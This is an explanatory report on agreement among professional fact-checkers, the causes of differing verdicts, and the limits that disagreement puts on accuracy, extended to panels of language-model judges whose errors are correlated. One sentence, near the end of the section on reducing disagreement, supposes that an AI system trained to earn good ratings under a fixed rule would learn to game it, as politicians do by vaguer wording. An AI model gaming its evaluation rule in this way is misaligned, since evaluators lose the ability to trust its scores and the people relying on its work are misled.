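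The FACTors dataset would allow a much broader comparison, because Altuncu and colleagues kept conflicting verdicts on shared claims so that others could study them. However, calculating agreement directly from their simplified labels would be risky, because the labelling software is only about 85 percent accurate. If the software labelled both verdicts on a claim and its errors were independent, both labels would be right only about 72 percent of the time. Two organisations that always agreed could then appear to disagree on about a quarter of their shared claims.

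### When fact-checkers do not choose the claims

In all these comparisons, the organisations chose which claims to check. Allen and colleagues instead gave three professional fact-checkers the same 207 news articles. Facebook had picked the articles using automated signals that an article was widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about politics or health. Each fact-checker researched every article and rated it true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

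All three fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49.3 percent of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42 percent, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.38, at the upper end of the "fair" range.

The 49.3 percent is a stricter measure of agreement than Lim's 64 percent, because three people are less likely to be unanimous than two. Two of these fact-checkers picked at random would have agreed on about 63 percent of the articles, almost the same rate Lim found for two organisations. With even more raters, unanimity can fall even if underlying agreement stays the same. The Washington Stand reports that in a 2023 study by Aslett and colleagues, between four and six fact-checkers rated each of 265 articles and were unanimous on 44.6 percent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, slightly higher than in Allen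 and colleagues' study.

These fact-checkers worked individually, without an editorial panel. An organisation's internal review might remove some of the variation before publication, but two organisations' panels could still reach different verdicts. The articles were also not a random sample of news, because Facebook's system had looked for suspicious ones. Even so, kappas of around 0.4 give some reason to think that agreement is no better, and may be slightly worse, when fact-checkers don't choose the material themselves.

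In the more recent *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts with fact-checking experience judged individual claims from chatbots' answers about the news. They could see the question, the full answer and the date, and could search for evidence. They were told to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous or legitimately disputed claims true. This rule should prevent many disagreements, because two experts who both find the evidence inconclusive must both answer "true". When experts still differed, a more senior one chose the final label.

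Wilde and colleagues also had experts sort the sources that chatbots cited into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team revised the guidelines. A second group of experts, labelling new sources, reached 0.83. The second group agreed less on whether a cited outlet was state-controlled media, with an alpha of 0.69 against 0.93 for the first group.

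### Why the studies appear to conflict

People can support almost any view of fact-checkers by choosing one of these figures. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) cites a 2018 paper by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral as evidence of "a very high level of agreement" among professional organisations, while The Washington Stand uses results from Lim, Allen and Aslett to argue that fact-checking is subjective.

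| Study | What was compared | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | 150 claims in 2008 and 2012 campaign ads | Two-way verdict | 95–100% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and FactCheck.org on 21 Trump statements | True or false | 100% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact and the *Post* on 109 Trump statements | Degree of deceptiveness | Correlation of 0.45 |
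| Lim, 2017 draft | PolitiFact and the *Post* on 71 claims | Scale cut in the middle | About 79%; kappa of 0.52 reported for the ratings |
| Lim, 2018 article | PolitiFact and the *Post* on 77 claims | Five points | 64%; kappa 0.47 |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations, 142 overlapping checks | Agreed verdict or not | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims | Original ratings | 69.6% |
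| Lee and colleagues | The same 749 claims | True and false sides combined | 74.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | The same 749 claims | Contradictions after manual review | 1 claim |
| Allen and colleagues | Three individuals on 207 assigned articles | Four categories | 63% for an average pair; kappa 0.38 |

Much of the variation in agreement rates comes from the rating scale. The studies that counted only identical ratings on a scale of several steps as agreement found rates between 63 and 70 percent, despite covering different organisations, subjects and countries. The figures near 100 percent come from verdicts with only two options. Changing what counted as a disagreement also took Lee and colleagues from 228 disagreements to one in the same data.

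The choice of claims also affects how often fact-checkers agree. Campaign advertisements and Trump's most doubtful statements include many clear falsehoods, on which fact-checkers tend to agree, while candidates' remarks in debates and speeches probably include more half-truths. Adjustments after the fact widen the gap between studies. Lee and colleagues explained away most of the disagreements they found and reported only the rest, whereas Lim counted every mismatch in the headline figures.

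Some of the variation in agreement is probably real and depends on the topic. Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) compared PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Post* on three politically divisive subjects. According to Lee and colleagues, the organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, also read the study as showing that agreement varies by topic. Three subjects are too few to calculate a useful rate of agreement, and the organisations may have been rating different statements about the debt.

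Allen and colleagues' data suggest the same thing and avoid that problem, since everyone rated the same articles. They also had the fact-checkers score each article's accuracy in more detail. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. With only about 100 articles in each group, the difference could be partly due to chance.

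## Why do fact-checkers reach different verdicts?

When fact-checkers reach different verdicts, it is usually because they use different rating scales or answer slightly different questions, and less often because they draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. The most detailed data come from Lee and colleagues, who read all 228 pairs of claims that Snopes and PolitiFact rated differently and assigned each pair a main reason for the difference.

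| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Share of the 228 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes has ratings that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | 43% | Labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire |
| The organisations focused on different things | 59 | 26% | A pay rise for Congress |
| The claims only looked alike | 57 | 25% | Deaths at the Capitol riot |
| One organisation checked earlier | 13 | 6% | DMX and the COVID-19 vaccine |
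| The verdicts contradict each other | 1 | 0.4% | Ben Carson on voter fraud |

### Scales that do not line up

Snopes uses a five-point scale from True to False, plus labels for particular kinds of falsehood. Even if Snopes and PolitiFact found the same facts about a real photograph with a false caption, Snopes might rate it Miscaptioned, while PolitiFact would have to choose a degree of truth, probably False.

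Merging neighbouring ratings reconciled only 35 of the 228 pairs, so at least 63 of the 98 scale differences remained. Lee and colleagues had also merged PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" rating with "False" before counting, and would almost certainly have found more mismatches if they hadn't.

Other organisations' scales are no easier to translate. In *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, Fernández-Roldán and Teira (2024) compared PolitiFact's scale with those of Newtral in Spain and Pagella Politica in Italy and found that the three correspond only at True and False. For example, Newtral places Half True directly below True, whereas PolitiFact has another rating in between.

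### Four pairs of verdicts

Snopes gave a rating of False to the claim that members of Congress had voted in 2022 to give themselves a 21 percent pay rise, while PolitiFact rated almost the same claim Mostly False. Both found that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because a 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. To reach the same rating, the organisations would have to agree on how much credit to give a false claim for resembling something true, and more research into salaries would not settle that.

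Fact-checkers can also differ in focus across whole subjects. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three organisations and found that these differed substantially in the questions they asked as well as in their answers.

The 57 pairs of claims that only looked alike are not disagreements. In the Capitol riot pair, Snopes rated the claim that five people died as True, and PolitiFact rated the claim that only one person died as False, so if Snopes was right, PolitiFact was too.

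In the third example, the rapper DMX was rumoured to have had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated the rumour Unproven on 9 April 2021. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False, in an article that cited the Snopes check. Lee and colleagues attribute this pair and 12 others to timing, since evidence can emerge between one check and the next.

Timing may not fully explain the different verdicts, because in all 13 pairs Snopes left the claim unproven and PolitiFact rejected it. PolitiFact has no rating for unproven claims and places the burden of proof on the speaker, so it might have rated some of these claims False even on the same day as Snopes and with the same evidence.

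The one contradiction concerned Ben Carson, a Republican presidential candidate in 2016. In a 2014 column on immigration reform, Carson wrote that "anyone" caught up in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. An image that later spread on social media quoted him as saying that illegal immigrants caught voting should be stripped of their citizenship. Snopes treated the quotation as a slight paraphrase of the column and rated the claim Mostly True in February 2017. Two years later, PolitiFact rated a Facebook post with the same message Mostly False.

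The dispute was mainly about whom "anyone" covered. Snopes took it to mean undocumented immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American. Neither reading makes complete sense, because undocumented immigrants have no US citizenship to lose and, as PolitiFact pointed out, it was unclear where a deported American would go.

PolitiFact accepted that Carson might have meant what the post said, but objected that the post attributed an apparently made-up quotation to him. The organisations therefore disagreed about what Carson meant, and apparently about how loosely a post may quote someone, but not about what he had written. Lee and colleagues could reasonably have counted this pair as a difference in focus, which would have left no contradictions.

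### Vague words and unclear borders

Lim found that fact-checkers agreed less often in the ambiguous middle of the scale, and Lee and colleagues take this to mean that disagreement is especially common when politicians use ambiguous language. Nieminen and Sankari give examples from PolitiFact's archive. To rate these claims, PolitiFact had to decide what poll numbers show "high unpopularity", how far ratings must fall to be "way down", and what sort of election defeat is a "shellacking". Two fact-checkers could look at the same numbers and set these limits differently.

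It is also hard to agree on which claims are too vague to check. Nieminen and Sankari each coded the same fifth of their sample, and their chance-corrected agreement on vagueness was only 0.53. They attribute the low figure partly to the small number of vague claims and partly to real differences of opinion.

The rating definitions also leave room for judgement. PolitiFact rates a statement True if it is accurate with "nothing significant missing", and Mostly True if it is accurate but needs clarification or additional information. It gave a True to Nancy Pelosi's statement that the House of Representatives had never sued a sitting president, while noting that she understated past clashes between the two branches. It gave a Mostly True to Donald Trump's statement that murders in US cities had seen their largest increase in 45 years, mainly because he left out the earlier decline. Nieminen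 and Sankari found it hard to say whether these ratings were consistent, because both depend on how significant an omission is.

Fact-checkers' individual habits may add to the variation. Lee and colleagues found that some Snopes writers gave an unusually large share of True or False ratings, while others more often chose middle ratings such as Mixture. They suggest that the writers have different areas of expertise. The writers covered different claims, so the data can't show whether two writers would have rated the same claim differently.

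The problem is worse when researchers have to match two organisations' scales. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, told Poynter that the line between Two and Three Pinocchios was fuzzy. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, said that Two Pinocchios could be equivalent to either Half True or Mostly False. In Lim's draft, 7 of the 15 pairs that fell on opposite sides of the scale had adjacent ratings, so a small difference in judgement could explain them. The other 8 must have been at least two steps apart. Unclear borders between ratings explain these less convincingly, although some of the gaps would be smaller if Lim had matched the scales differently.

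Researchers can no longer repeat this comparison on new claims. Ryan reports that the *Post* abandoned the column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025.

### Claims that are not plain facts

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, trace the problem to the claims being checked. They say fact-checkers wrongly assume that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them. They object to treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate. They also criticise checks of causal claims.

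A claim with several parts can get different verdicts even if fact-checkers agree on each part. Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that numbers were similar across the country. Nieminen and Sankari considered the first part wholly true. Iowa had 64 beds or somewhat more, depending on how they were counted. The third part looked doubtful, because Iowa had 2 beds per 100,000 people, compared with 11.7 nationwide. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True. A fact-checker who gave more weight to the national comparison could have justified a lower rating with the same figures.

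Fact-checkers can rate a prediction only on how plausible it seems. PolitiFact gave a "Mostly True" rating to Mitt Romney's statement that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain, after experts agreed that this could happen. Nieminen and Sankari object that being plausible does not make a prediction "mostly" true. Another organisation might hear the same expert opinion and rate the claim differently, or refuse to rate it.

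Causal claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, and two fact-checkers could weigh the evidence about that differently. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticises PolitiFact for rating Trump's claim to have stopped six wars "Mostly False". It argues that with no definitive account of what would have happened without him, the rating is just a difference of opinion about the evidence. This goes too far as a general rule, since evidence can make a causal claim much more or less likely.

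In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She also accused them of overgeneralising and of offering no numbers to support some of their anecdotal criticisms. Her own study found that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and she argued that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

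In a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He also said that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or disputed causes.

Nieminen and Sankari later took a random sample of 66 fact-checks a year from PolitiFact's national archive for 2007 to 2019, which avoids Amazeen's objection about irregular outlets. Of the 846 checks that rated a claim's truth, 279 (33 percent) involved bundled claims and 92 (11 percent) involved claims the researchers considered uncheckable, such as predictions, opinions and vague statements.

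Both percentages depend on the coding rules. The 33 percent includes some claims that PolitiFact quoted in full but rated only in part, and it excludes bundles that PolitiFact rated True because every part was true. The 11 percent would probably be higher if the researchers had treated causal claims as uncheckable, as Uscinski and Butler might have wanted. The researchers acknowledge borderline cases. They gave Trump's statement that he had been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama as an example of an uncheckable claim, but a reviewer replied that fact-checkers often make reasoned evaluations without an agreed measure, and that no measure is perfectly agreed on.

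Uscinski and Butler therefore identified a common problem, but most of the claims PolitiFact rated were checkable by these fairly strict criteria. Amazeen's finding of consistency doesn't settle the dispute, because broad agreement on whether claims are accurate is little evidence of how fact-checkers handle predictions or disputed causes. It is also unclear how much disagreement bundled, causal or predictive claims produce, because Nieminen and Sankari studied only one organisation, and Lee and colleagues did not record which of their 228 pairs involved such claims.

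### Political leaning

Fact-checkers' politics could affect their verdicts, but the evidence is weak. According to Fernández-Roldán and Teira, preliminary studies of leading American fact-checkers suggest that they rate right-wing politicians' statements false more often than left-wing politicians' statements. Totals by party can't show whether this happens because right-wing politicians make more false statements, because fact-checkers choose more of their doubtful statements to check, or because fact-checkers judge their statements more harshly.

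Nieminen and Sankari found that PolitiFact did not concentrate on one side, but their test required only that the sample include checks of different parties and groups, so even a very uneven split would have passed. Altuncu and colleagues summarise a study of the Spanish fact-checker Newtral that examined 313 checks and interviewed staff. The study attributed the results to journalistic decisions and flexible use of the verification rules rather than to systematic bias.

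Altuncu and colleagues tried to measure the political leaning of the 39 organisations in FACTors. They ran each article through an existing language model that estimates how likely a text is to lean left, centre or right. They kept only the most probable label, scored it −1, 0 or 1, and averaged the scores for each organisation. More organisations appeared to lean left than right, though a significant number leaned right. The researchers say that the scores are not decisive and are limited by the model's accuracy.

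The scores would be weak evidence about verdicts even if the model were accurate. The model classifies articles by their wording. A fact-check has to quote and discuss the claim it examines, so its wording partly reflects the subject and the speaker. Keeping only the top label discards the model's uncertainty, so an article with a 40 percent probability of leaning left can count the same as one with 99 percent. The organisations also work in countries where "left" and "right" can mean different things.

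A better test would compare how organisations with different leanings rate the same claims, to see whether each is more lenient towards its own side. This would still miss any bias the organisations share, because a shared bias produces matching verdicts. Researchers would also need to record whom each verdict helps. In the Carson case, PolitiFact's harsher rating arguably helped Carson, because it rejected a quotation that made him look foolish.

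### How far the manual sorting can be trusted

Lee and colleagues make a good case that Snopes and PolitiFact seldom contradict each other outright. In their examples, articles with different ratings often report compatible facts. Their count of one contradiction is much less certain, because the reviewers were explaining differences they already knew about.

The appendix *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* describes the method. An undergraduate and the first author independently decided whether each of the 228 pairs of claims really matched, then discussed their differences and set aside 57 pairs. The student wrote down reasons for the other 171 disagreements, and the first author grouped these reasons into four themes and assigned each pair the most relevant one. All the authors then reviewed the results and discussed any conflicts until they agreed.

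This gave several people a chance to catch mistakes, but the appendix doesn't report how often they chose the same reason before discussion. The categories are also broad, and "differences in focus" could cover almost any dispute about what a claim means or which facts matter. Each pair received only one theme, so a pair with both a scale difference and a real dispute could appear in the table as a scale difference.

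A stricter reader might count all 59 differences in focus and all 13 timing cases as substantive disagreements, along with the Carson pair, for a total of 73 of the 749 matching claims, or about 10 percent. The true number is probably between 1 and 73, depending on how much interpretation one excuses. Reviewers could narrow the range by writing down the exact question each article answers and deciding whether the questions match, with the ratings hidden until they finish.

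The adjustment also depends on information that a training dataset may leave out. The public version of FACTors contains claims, verdicts, dates and links, but Altuncu and colleagues removed the full articles for copyright reasons. A system trained only on this dataset could use the dates to spot some differences in timing, but it would lack the explanation about office budgets that reconciles two ratings of the congressional pay rise.

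Grouping claims can make this worse. A model trained on the two Capitol riot claims separately would receive two consistent examples. If a developer treated them as one claim, the model would receive the labels True and False for the same input. FACTors gives overlapping claims a shared identification number, but Altuncu and colleagues did not check these matches by hand, so they warn that some are probably wrong.

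### Which disagreements would remain

A more exact question would remove the 57 false matches and many disputes over bundled claims. Nieminen and Sankari recommend rating each part of a bundled claim separately. Specifying the measure in advance would also prevent some disagreements about statistics. Newtral rated as True a politician's claim that Andalusia had the same number of graduates as countries like Germany, because it took the claim to be about percentages. As a claim about absolute numbers, it would be false, since Germany has roughly ten times as many people.

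A shared scale would remove most of the mismatches caused by labels such as Miscaptioned, but fact-checkers would still disagree about where one rating ends and the next begins. The three fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study rated the same articles using the same four categories, and all three agreed on only about half of the articles.

Giving fact-checkers the same evidence should resolve disagreements that arise because one of them checked too early. Time will also settle many predictions, but not those about events that can no longer happen, such as claims PolitiFact has rated about what a policy would have done if it had passed. Fact-checkers may also weigh the same sources differently. Fernández-Roldán and Teira note that the International Fact-Checking Network's code allows for conflicting evidence but has no guidance on how to weigh it.

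If Lee and colleagues' categories are right, these three remedies could in principle deal with the scale differences, the false matches and the timing cases, which make up 168 of the 228 pairs. The remaining 60, about 8 percent of all the matching claims, are the differences in focus and the Carson pair. This is a rough estimate, because a more exact question would resolve some differences in focus, and some apparent scale differences may hide disagreements about how serious an omission is.

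Fact-checkers are most likely to keep disagreeing about what a speaker meant, how much an omission matters, and what would have happened otherwise. Asking an exact question can avoid some of these disagreements without resolving them. For example, fact-checkers could easily agree on whether Carson's column contained a particular sentence, but readers probably wanted to know what he was proposing.

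Organisations could force more agreement by replacing judgement with strict rules. Fernández-Roldán and Teira argue that such rules would make verdicts easier to reproduce, but that politicians would learn to avoid bad ratings by making their statements vaguer. Adding "reportedly" to a false claim might be enough. An AI system trained to earn good ratings under a fixed rule would have a similar incentive.

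## What does agreement between experts show about their accuracy?

Disagreement between two judges limits how accurate they can both be, but two judges who always agree could both be wrong every time. To learn more from agreement, researchers must assume something about how the judges' mistakes are related, usually that they are independent. On panels of AI judges, the mistakes are far from independent.

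### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose two judges answer the same true-or-false questions, each of which has one correct answer, and disagree on a share d of them. In every disagreement exactly one judge is wrong, which adds d/2 to their average error rate. If they are also wrong together on a share b of the questions, then

average accuracy = 1 − d/2 − b

Since b cannot be negative, average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. This limit also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, because at least one judge is wrong whenever the judges disagree.

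PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* gave matching verdicts on 64 percent of Lim's claims. If each claim had one correct rating, their average accuracy was at most 82 percent. The calculation can't show how the errors were divided. One organisation could have been right every time and the other 64 percent of the time.

Adding a third judge can lower the highest average accuracy that is possible given how often the judges disagree. Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers were unanimous on 49.3 percent of articles, split two to one on 42 percent, and all disagreed on the rest. At best, all three were right on the first group, two on the second, and one on the third, which would make their average accuracy about 80 percent.

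Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, turns this reasoning into an alarm that doesn't require the correct answers. A program checks every possible answer key to see whether all the judges could have met a required accuracy. If no key allows it, at least one judge is less accurate than required, though the alarm can't identify which. In a demonstration, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. No possible answer key would have made both graders more than 46 percent accurate on all three options.

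Corrada-Emmanuel wants researchers to report such limits whenever they build an answer key from experts who disagree. The human experts behind that chatbot dataset agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time, so an average pair of them can be at most 90 percent accurate.

### Why agreement proves less

Agreement says more about accuracy if the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question makes the other's no more likely. If both have accuracy p, they are both right on a share p² of true-or-false questions and both wrong on (1 − p)², so their rate of agreement is

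a = p² + (1 − p)²

If the judges are right more than half the time, solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. If they agree on 82 percent of questions, p is 0.9. The condition is necessary because two judges who were each wrong 90 percent of the time would also agree on 82 percent of questions.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Under that assumption, both judges are wrong on only 1 percent of questions (0.1 × 0.1), which puts their accuracy just below the 91 percent ceiling. Without it, they could be wrong on all 82 percent of the questions where they agree, and their average accuracy could be as low as 9 percent.

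In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate labels. In a collection of texts that one of them helped build, annotators marking names tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones, so they agreed more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Accurate judges can have a low kappa because kappa depends on the share of claims that are true. If two independent judges each correctly classify 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, their kappa is 0.64 when half the claims are true, but 0.34 when 8 percent are.

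Fact-checkers often use the same official data and read each other's work, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Copying produces even more agreement without adding evidence. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* looked at posts on Twitter, now X, to which users had replied with links to professional fact-checks. When a post had several such replies, on average 97.9 percent of them supported the majority verdict. But the people replying were passing on verdicts from three websites, and some may have linked to the same article.

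### Voting, weighting and estimating error rates

The simplest way to combine several judges' verdicts on a claim is to take the most common one. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* used the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as each article's label. The mathematical case for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If judges are each right more than half the time and err independently, a larger panel's majority is more likely to be right. The majority of three such judges who are each 80 percent accurate is right 90 percent of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98 percent of the time.

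Altuncu and colleagues object that simple majority voting treats all fact-checkers as equally credible and thorough, and as free of political bias. Weighted voting drops the assumption of equal credibility. If judges err independently and a claim is beforehand as likely to be true as false, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A judge who is right 90 percent of the time should therefore outvote two who are each right 70 percent of the time.

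The weights are hard to determine. Altuncu and colleagues propose credibility scores based on an organisation's publishing statistics and estimated political leaning, but neither measures how often the organisation's verdicts are correct. Scoring organisations by how often they agree with the majority would be circular, and would penalise any that was right when the majority was wrong.

The Dawid–Skene method estimates the judges' error rates and the correct answers together. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records in which the patient's true response was unknown. A program starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from it. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, then repeats both steps until the estimates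 barely change.

The result can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with two categories, which could be true and false. Suppose 20 percent of claims are true, and three judges have these habits:

| Judge | Says "true" when the claim is true | Says "true" when the claim is false | Verdict on this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | True |
| B | 65% | 30% | True |
| C | 90% | 20% | False |

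The probability that the claim is true and receives these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. The probability that it is false and receives them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The claim therefore has only an 11 percent chance of being true, despite the two-to-one vote. A and B often call false claims true, and most claims are false to begin with.

This method also makes demanding assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two: each judge behaves consistently throughout, and the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. The method also doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out. If a hard question misleads most of the judges in the same way, the method will probably treat their mistake as the correct answer and lower its estimate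 of the accuracy of any judge who got it right.

The model also needs more overlap than fact-checkers usually provide. If two organisations rate claims true or false, there are four possible combinations of verdicts. Their shares must add up to 100 percent, so only three of them are independent, but the model has five unknowns: the share of true claims and two error rates for each organisation. With three organisations, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns, which is just enough. In FACTors, claims checked by more than one organisation had about 2.5 checks on average. Having many organisations overlap in different combinations could partly compensate, but only if each organisation's error rates were the same across all its subjects.

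### Nine judges, about two votes

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, it is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above one divided by the correlation, which is 2.5 here.

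In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

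The panel's majority was right 72 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of items, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent judges.

The best single model almost equalled the panel on the main dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others, but nobody can identify the best model without an answer key. More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. For example, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7 percent on the main dataset, slightly worse than simple voting.

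Ambiguity in the sentence pairs can't explain most of the correlation. The human majority is not always correct, and on some ambiguous pairs the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a separate test with fixed answers.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.36, among 21 AI judges used to check labels for online shopping data. Together the judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A panel of correlated judges can therefore be useful, but the number of judges is a poor guide to its reliability.

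It is unclear how much variety among models helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in that study consisted of models from different companies.

Newer models also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, as judged by the human labels, the language models gave the same answer 96 percent of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50 percent of the time. On tasks with graded scales, all these judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This may be partly because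 the human raters followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" are differences in how to use the scale.

Human panels may be more diverse. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew labels at random from the pooled human answers, which ignores any tendency of particular people to err together. Researchers can't make the same calculation for fact-checkers on contested claims, because they would need an answer key to identify the errors.

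### Can a crowd match professional fact-checkers?

A crowd of ordinary people might match a few experts because the people in it make independent errors. Allen and colleagues tested whether a crowd could do this by showing 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening sentences of articles that their fact-checkers had researched in full. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. The average rating of eight laypeople who also saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

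Allen and colleagues' comparison favoured the crowd. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) points out that they compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is less noisy and therefore easier to match. When the crowd and a fact-checker were each used to predict the scores of a single other fact-checker, the crowd did slightly worse.

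Resnick and colleagues had four journalists and groups of 54 laypeople rate how misleading 368 articles were. They then measured how well each panel, whether of journalists or laypeople, predicted the ratings of a journalist who was not on it. One journalist's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with another's, and the average of three journalists' ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the fourth's. About 15 laypeople matched the three journalists if each layperson had first searched for evidence. Even 54 laypeople who had done no research could not match two journalists.

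A third group of laypeople read links that the searchers had found instead of searching themselves. They agreed with one another more than the searchers did, and individually they predicted a journalist's rating equally well. But averaging their ratings improved the predictions less, and even the average of 54 of them did not match three journalists. Resnick and colleagues suggest that reading the same links gave them correlated errors. If so, giving judges the same evidence can make them agree more while making their combined verdict less useful.

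The researchers explain the results with a simple model, in which a judgement is the truth plus an offset shared by the group plus individual noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the shared offset, a systematic error. In the group that searched, the average ratings of two random panels of 18 laypeople correlated at 0.94, while a panel's average correlated at 0.74 with a single journalist's ratings. Much of that gap probably reflects noise in the journalist's ratings. The data can't show whether the journalists had an offset of their own, because the researchers had no better standard to compare them with.

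By contrast, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Moderating with the Mob* that ordinary users cannot identify false news in real time as well as professionals can. Crowds of 25 matched the professionals' majority verdict on 62 percent of articles, compared with 69 percent for a single professional. Resnick and colleagues note that with only 135 articles, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Timing may also matter, because Godel and colleagues collected ratings within three days of publication, when there was less for an untrained person to find, while the other two studies used ratings collected weeks or months later.

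The volunteers who write Community Notes are a different sort of crowd because they choose what to check. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) found that contributors to an early version of the system used largely different sources from professional fact-checkers. The contributors' results were comparable to the professionals' in most settings but inconsistent on some topics. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) documents that some notes cite professional fact-checks, so the volunteers are not fully independent of the professionals.

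*Community Notes vs. Snoping* found 581 posts that had both a note and a reply linking to a professional fact-check. The two verdicts agreed on 80.2 percent of them, so the average accuracy of the two sides was at most about 90 percent. But only 117 of the posts had a "not misleading" verdict from at least one side. If both figures count posts in the same way, the two sides disagreed on about 115 posts and agreed on "not misleading" for only about two. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be close to zero.

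This doesn't show that either side was inaccurate. If all 581 posts were misleading and each side independently got 10 percent of them wrong, they would agree on 82 percent, and kappa would also be about zero. The figures would look much the same if both sides had called nearly everything misleading without checking. Some apparent disagreements may also come from mismatched pairs, because software matched the fact-checks to the posts. In a test of that software, human raters scored about a fifth of its matches below "somewhat related".

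### When there is no answer key

All these calculations assume that each question has one correct answer, so the ceiling on accuracy does not apply to underspecified questions. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that an alarm may mean either that a judge is inaccurate or that the test has no valid answer key.

Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings to 228 of 749 matching claims. If at least one of them was wrong each time, their average accuracy was at most 85 percent. Counting only the 73 differences that a strict reader might call substantive raises this maximum to 95 percent, and counting only the one contradiction that Lee and colleagues accepted raises it to 99.9 percent. The formula can't be used to choose between these figures, because the choice depends on whether the two organisations were answering the same question.

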